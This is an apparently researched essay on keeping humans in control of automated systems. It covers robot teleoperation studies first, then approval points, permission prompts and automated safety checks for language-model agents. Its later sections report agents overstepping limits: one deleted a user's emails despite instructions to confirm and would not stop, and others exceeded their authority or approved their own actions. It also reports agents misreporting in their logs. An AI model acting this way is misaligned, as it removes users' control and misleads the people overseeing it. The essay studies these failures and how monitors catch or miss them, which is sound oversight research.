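More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make failures harder to handle. The evidence that it reduced awareness was weaker. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Workload fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

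The meta-analysis is best known for identifying a boundary between systems that only gather or analyze information and systems that also recommend or choose an action. In the six experiments that included both kinds, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90. This suggests that people cope much better with a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves.

That is plausible, but the figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so an experiment in which automation always added one second to recovery could have the same tau as one in which it always added ten minutes.

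Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider different in kind from simple systems. They would rather develop design principles by observing those workplaces. Johnson (2025), in a paper on human-centered industry, instead describes the trade-off as clear. It does seem clear as a general tendency, but not clear enough for a designer to predict how much slower a particular operator will be.

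The experiment closest to robotics fits the tendency well. Li, Wickens and colleagues studied different stages of automation in simulated robot-arm tasks, under normal and abnormal conditions. More automation consistently improved routine performance, reduced workload and lowered awareness. The meta-analysis apparently used an early version of these results.

### Working out where the robot is

An operator can also lose track of the situation without any automation. Many remote robots send back little more than a camera picture, and researchers compare working from it to looking at the world through a soda straw. The operator may not see an obstacle beside the wheels, or may forget that the camera is pointing to one side and misjudge which way the robot will move.

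Holly Yanco, Jill Drury and Jean Scholtz studied this problem among operators of urban search and rescue robots. Yanco and Drury reported in *Where am I?* (2004) that operators spent an average of about 30% of their time trying to work out where the robot was and what was around it. In a 20-minute search, that would leave 14 minutes for moving the robot and looking for victims.

These operators had difficulties even though they were in constant contact with their robots, so full manual control doesn't guarantee that a person knows what is happening. It may even reduce their awareness of the wider scene, because steering takes up attention they could have used to look around.

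### Replaying the last few seconds

An operator with several robots often starts with even less information. By the time a robot asks for help, the operator may have helped two others and forgotten what this one was doing. Sellner and colleagues therefore had the Trestle software keep a recording of the last few seconds, which it could replay to the operator with a request for help. They then tested how long the replay should be and what it should show.

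The 32 participants watched attempts to dock a beam and had to identify why the robot had asked for help. The researchers compared four displays:

- video from the Roving Eye, the team's camera robot
- the Roving Eye's video and a drawing of the relative positions of the beam and node
- the Roving Eye's video and two other videos, one looking down from the Crane and one from outside the workspace
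- all of these together

The researchers combined each display with four lengths (a still picture and clips of 5, 10 and 20 seconds), making 16 combinations. Each participant completed six trials with each of four combinations. Across all participants there were 768 trials, an average of 48 per combination. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor any one display or length.

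Before starting, participants read about the robots and saw one example of each of seven kinds of failure. Between trials they played a video game, to imitate an operator who is busy with something else. The results were different for speed and accuracy:

| | Fastest answers | Most accurate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 5 or 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Display | The Roving Eye's video, with or without the drawing | The Roving Eye's video with the two other videos |

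Timing started at the beginning of the clip, and participants couldn't answer until it had finished, so their recorded time for a 10-second clip included those 10 seconds. They were still significantly slower with a single picture, which involved no such wait. Watching the clip must therefore have saved them more than 10 seconds of thinking, which is strong evidence that a short replay is worth the time.

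The same timing method puts the longest clip at a disadvantage, because people could answer faster with 20 seconds of video than with 10 only if the extra footage saved them more than 10 seconds. Sellner and colleagues suggest that additional footage becomes less useful because people can process and remember only so much. That may be true, but the longer recorded times don't show that anyone found the extra footage confusing.

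Ten seconds looks like the best compromise. It was one of the two fastest lengths, and it was significantly more accurate than a still picture but not significantly less accurate than 20 seconds. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (2006), a conference paper about the experiment, differs from the journal version by giving 10 seconds of the three videos as the most accurate combination. This is another reason not to make much of the difference between 10 and 20 seconds.

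The extra videos made people slower, probably because they had to combine several views in their heads. Adding the drawing didn't significantly slow them down or improve their accuracy.

The value of extra video depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Suppose using the video takes an operator 10 more seconds, and a wrong diagnosis wastes 150 seconds on an unsuccessful repair. The video then saves time overall if it raises accuracy by more than 10/150, or about 7 percentage points. If a wrong repair could bend the beam, a smaller improvement would justify the extra time.

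The participants only had to diagnose the failure, choosing from seven kinds they had already seen. A real operator also has to fix it, and might encounter a failure that isn't on the list. Sellner and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with experts, who may need only a shorter clip. The results still gave the Trestle software awareness times to use in its rule for requesting help.

### What operators need at each layer

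A 10-second replay seems to conflict with Bainbridge's account of operators who took up to half an hour to get a feel for a plant. But these operators were preparing to run a whole process for a shift, while the participants in the replay experiment had to explain one failed docking. The amount of background a person needs depends on what they are about to do:

| What the person is about to do | What they mainly need to know | What could help |
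| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer the arm | Its position and movement, the contact forces, and where the camera is pointing | Holding the arm still at first, and showing a wider view |
| Carry out one step | What the robot tried, what it expected, and the state of the parts involved | A short replay and the result of the last check |
| Change the plan | What has been done, what has changed, and why tasks are in this order | A record of changes with reasons, and time to study it |

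The replay experiment directly supports only the middle row; the other two are inferred from how the layers work. Ten seconds of video can show a jammed beam, but not that an inspection has to happen before noon because the expert's shift ends then. An operator would need to know that reason before moving the inspection. The checklist on the TaskBoard could show which steps were finished, but not why the planner had chosen their order.

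A full history would be just as unhelpful to someone taking over an arm that is pressing against a panel. They need to know the direction and strength of the force immediately, and can learn later why the robot was working on the panel. A display that showed everything at every layer would make both people search for the few facts they need.

The right response also depends on how much time is available. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. Where a process has to keep running, well-practiced manual actions can sometimes give the operator time to think. A stationary arm holding a battery can usually stay still while its operator works out what is happening, but a robot catching a drifting object has to deal with a failure itself because it can't wait.

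Stopping the robot doesn't guarantee that the operator will understand the scene. The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped when its remote assistant misjudged the school bus's signals. A clearer view of the bus might have prevented the mistake, but a longer history of the trip probably would not have, because the assistant needed just one fact about the present.

### The cost of keeping people involved

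Researchers often recommend an intermediate level of automation so that people stay involved. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that any one level was best, because each increase in automation seemed to make failures harder to handle. They recommended that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions when the ability to take over is important.

Keeping operators involved can add to their workload. The two operators of the Trestle robots rated teleoperation about twice as demanding as sliding autonomy. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which adding a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Similarly, the students in Kaber and Endsley's study may have understood less when they had more to do.

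A simple calculation shows when the price is worth paying. Suppose more automation saves g seconds on each task that goes well, but makes each failure take L seconds longer to resolve. If the chance of a failure is p, the average saving per task is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Automation saves time on average as long as the failure rate p is less than g / (g + L), where g is the time it saves on a normal task and L is the time it adds to a failed one. If it saves 30 seconds on a normal task and adds 10 minutes to a failure, the limit is 30/630, or about 5%. With a failure rate of 1%, the automation saves about 24 seconds per task. With the 25% failure rate of the Trestle robots, it would add more than two minutes per task.

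L is fixed in the formula, but Bainbridge's argument implies that it grows as failures become rarer and operators get less practice. The formula also includes only time. If a slow takeover could destroy a spacecraft, designers might reasonably keep a person involved even though this slows every normal task.

Operators need to do more than watch to stay involved. An operator who only watches a screen will have trouble staying attentive for an hour and will get no practice at controlling the robot. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm overall performance if it doesn't meaningfully reduce the operator's load or only makes that load more diffuse. Replacing steering with watching could have this effect.

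Drivers' awareness also depends on what else they do while a car is automated. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of many experiments, found that drivers could be more aware with automation than without it if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects around them. Their awareness deteriorated if they turned to other tasks. Operators who answer a robot's requests between other jobs also divide their attention this way, because their work is designed to include those jobs.

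More recent work still disagrees about workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies in which partial automation led to an unsuitable level of workload and others in which workload was about the same as in manual driving. In robotics, novices who shared control in the 2026 construction experiment by Chen and colleagues had a lower workload, which makes shared control a promising way to keep people involved. But low workload alone doesn't show that they would take over well if the automation failed.

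For robots that can safely wait, it may be better to treat operators' skill and awareness as separate problems. Operators could maintain their skill by practicing briefly each shift on the real robot or a simulator, as Bainbridge suggested, and regain awareness by watching a replay when a robot calls them. Fifteen minutes of practice would take about 3% of an eight-hour shift, much less than constant involvement. Researchers could test this by giving one group regular practice, another replays and a third both, then introducing the same unexpected failures to all three weeks later.

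## What robot intervention suggests for approval points in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or operating a web browser. At an approval point, the agent waits for a person to allow, change or refuse its next action. Designers of these agents, like the designers of 3T, have to choose which decisions to give to a person and how large each one should be.

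### How agents stop for people

Most of the ways to intervene have a rough counterpart in 3T:

| What the person does | Example | Closest layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves or edits a plan | Tells the agent to buy a charger from the manufacturer's site | Planner |
| Answers a question | Chooses a substitute for a product that is out of stock | Planner or sequencer |
| Allows or refuses one tool call | Lets the agent run a command | Sequencer |
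| Interrupts and takes over | Picks a different seat on a booking page | Skill layer |

Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI offers all of these. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a lead agent that writes a plan in plain language and waits for the user to accept it. The lead agent then gives each step to another agent that handles the browser, code or files, and the lead agent checks whether the step is complete. Programmers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. The system always requests approval before uploading a file but never before scrolling a page. A separate language model judges doubtful cases, such as clicking a button.

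Commercial agents vary more. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four asked permission for individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to set permissions there, and it used Gmail freely. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

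As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action toward supervisory control. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

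Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer, and Anthropic cites their scale. A user may take several roles in one session, such as approving a plan, watching some of the work and then taking over the browser. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers also set limits beforehand and reviewed results afterward, so much of their oversight took place outside approval points.

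### Where the comparison breaks down

An operator who let a 3T robot grasp a handle was approving a routine that programmers had already written. In a language-model agent, the same model often writes the plan, chooses the next step and writes the command. Even in Magentic-UI, one lead agent plans and tracks the steps. If the model misreads the task, the plan, the step and the command can all be wrong in the same way, with no independent layer to catch the mistake.

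An agent's steps are also not fixed in advance, because they depend on what it finds. The shuttle-arm software had a list of 12 joint movements before the test began, so a user could have grouped them. On three of the four sets of tasks used to test Magentic-UI, the median plan had two steps, each of which could involve many clicks. On the fourth, a set of web games, the system made a new plan in about 53% of tasks. A user who accepts such a plan is therefore approving the goal more than the specific actions the agent will take.

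Finally, an action may have no sensor to confirm its effect. The TaskBoard's gripper had contact switches, but an agent's log is only its own account of what it did. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one agent listed "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9 selected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user ordering pizza who believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed two.

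Tests can act as sensors for software, but only for the faults they cover. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining confident. People therefore can't be relied on to catch faults that the tests don't cover unless something prompts them to look in the right place.

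### Approval fatigue

In 3T's semi-autonomous setting, the software asked who should do each step. Coding agents use the same arrangement on a much larger scale, with discouraging results. Users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a language model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

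The experiment somewhat favors the automatic check because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain part of the decline. The gap is still very large. People refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

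Developers' own accounts partly support this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they gave more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may therefore do better than the testers when a request looks unusual, though they may be less careful than they report.

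### Asking about groups of steps

The 3T team wanted users to be able to group steps and set breakpoints between them. Zhou and colleagues developed a way to calculate where to put the breakpoints. They noticed that people deal with an agent's errors in four stages: they check whether the result is right, look back for the first wrong step, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Zhou and colleagues assume that one wrong step spoils all the later ones, and they place the breakpoints to minimize the total expected time.

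A simplified version shows the trade-off. If each step succeeds with probability p and the person checks after n steps, the expected number of steps to redo is

n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

Zhou and colleagues' shopping task had eight steps. Each had an 87.5% chance of success and took 20 seconds to redo. If corrected steps work the second time, checking only at the end means an expected 68 seconds of repeated work. An extra check halfway reduces this to 44 seconds, so it saves time if it takes less than 24 seconds. Checking after every step reduces it to 20 seconds, but the six additional checks save only about 4 seconds each.

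If a more reliable agent gets 99% of steps right, the halfway check saves only about 3 seconds, so the main reason to include it would be the harm an error could do.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When errors came late, the checks made tasks slightly slower. These results directly support intermediate checkpoints, but the experiment had no condition in which people approved every step, so it doesn't show how much grouping steps improves on approving each one.

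Grouping by type of action worked less well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved every action, another had a model review the actions first, and a third group set rules in advance of "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

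| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they also reduced protection by 20 percentage points compared with approving each action. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison was not fully random and the result is less certain.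 Still, it contradicts the hope that people will read prompts more carefully if they have fewer to answer.

Plans may be a better unit for approval than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But a rejection may only be a request for a small change. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for six everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card, found that users easily misplaced their trust in plans that seemed plausible.

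### Re-reading files and pages after a person's changes

Software agents also have a handback problem. A user who takes over Magentic-UI's browser sees a request to tell the agent about any changes. As with robots, users can't report changes they don't notice.

An agent can often check for itself with little effort. It can compare a file with its earlier version in a fraction of a second, while a robot has to point a camera at each object. Claude Code's automatic check now receives a list of changes not yet committed to the project's history, which may include a person's recent edits, before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

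The case for routine re-reading still rests mainly on analogy. Magentic-UI's success rate on a set of research questions rose from 30% to 52% with help from a simulated user. That user gave advice and answers but never edited a page, so the experiment did not test handback. A direct test could have people change a file or form partway through a task and make the agent re-read it in only half the trials.

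An agent that re-reads a booking page can see that the user changed the seat, but not whether they wanted a window or just a lower price. If the page reloads and that seat is gone, the agent needs to know the user's reason before it can choose another.

### Showing recent work with a request

On the Trestle robots, a 10-second replay helped people diagnose a failure. The evidence from software agents is less favorable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI's record of its work, each with 12 people. In the first, users working with the agent got the cost of annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Participants found the record long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the answer.

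The researchers then tried three kinds of summary for finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. The final design listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. It made people 0.65 standard deviations faster at finding errors but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people missed an error, the new design also left them more confident in the agent than the old display did.

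These samples are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process was reasonable, which may explain why the Trestle replay worked better. The replay was video of the beam itself, whereas much of an agent's record is text that the agent wrote. The studies also mostly concerned finished tasks rather than requests for help partway through.

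Keeping the history short seems to help. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, each check took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, because people had to consider only the steps since the last one. A request to an overloaded user should therefore probably show the last few steps and direct evidence of their results, such as the changed lines of a file or the current page.

### Counting the person's time

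Before asking for help, the Trestle software compared how long the robot and the person would each need. Zhou and colleagues' schedule also counts the person's time, using estimates from a pilot study with 10 people. So the principle has had at least one successful test on a simulated software agent.

However, 78% of the time in their experiment went to waiting for the agent to act. Their model counts a second of waiting the same as a second of checking. This makes sense for someone watching one agent, but many Magentic-UI users wanted to do other work in the meantime. For them, waiting is a small burden and every checkpoint is an interruption. The schedule would need to include the time they take to return to the task and the time other agents spend waiting for them.

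Magentic-UI uses a simpler rule: it asks for clarification when necessary and for help only after the other agents have failed. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it asked for help in 10% of tasks. Its success rate improved to 52%, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and nobody measured how much effort its help would have taken a real person.

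Some questions are worth asking however good the agent is. In Anthropic's sample, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and requested missing credentials or access in 12%. Only the user can settle many of these. Two of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI preferred to get several questions at once, which would be an easy way to save their time.

### What an approval can miss

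A person who clicks "approve" may learn nothing about what the command did, whereas a person who steers a robot's gripper sees it move and gets some practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains.

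Designers can make an approval decision more concrete by listing the files a command would change and whether the user could restore them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and reversible deletions. These measures would help people judge an action's effects but would not give them the skill that comes from doing the work.

Agents also work faster than people can read. Magentic-UI's agents typically produce a new event every 5 seconds. If a person needs 15 seconds to understand each one, the agent will be 80 events ahead after 10 minutes. Like an operator working with a long signal delay, the person may object too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Agents therefore need a stop control outside the model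 that works even if the model ignores instructions.

A permission may also cover less than the agent assumes. When a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches," meaning old lines of development in a project, it tried to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. An ordinary English request does not limit the agent to a fixed set of methods, as a RAP does for "remove battery." Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. They also want users to be able to refuse one action without rejecting the whole approach, or to reject both. NASA's consent setting did not offer this choice, because refusing one step stopped the whole procedure.

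### Automatic checks, with people for serious cases

The best reply to these objections is to let software review routine actions and keep people for consequential ones. Claude Code's automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, works in stages:

1. Reading files, searching and editing files inside the project usually need no review.
2. A language model quickly screens other actions and flags anything doubtful.
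3. The model reconsiders flagged actions more carefully and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user authorized.
4. The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, people have to approve actions again.

The check receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

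Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the check also catches 89% of dangerous actions, as in the experiment with testers, it will flag about five actions per 1,000, and nearly one in five of those will be dangerous. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would have far fewer to read and a much better reason to read each one. Yan's results suggest that the person might still approve too many of them.

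The check also makes mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its authority, usually because it detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still went unblocked in the experiment with testers. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

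Its evidence from real work is weaker than its experimental evidence. Among sessions already flagged for safety review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Leaving people only the serious cases also brings back Bainbridge's problem, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, because they get little practice at the decisions that matter most. One remedy the paper discusses is a second human review for consequential actions. Another is to measure how well people oversee the agent. A company could do this by occasionally inserting a harmless test request, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

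People also need to know which decisions the software is making for them. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval," but Michael and Roesner found that the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They could not turn this off without blocking the tool. A draft email is harmless, but a user who relies on the setting would wrongly expect to see every request. The TaskBoard's checklist named the agent responsible for each step, and a similar label on each of a software agent's actions could show whether a person, a rule or a model had approved it.
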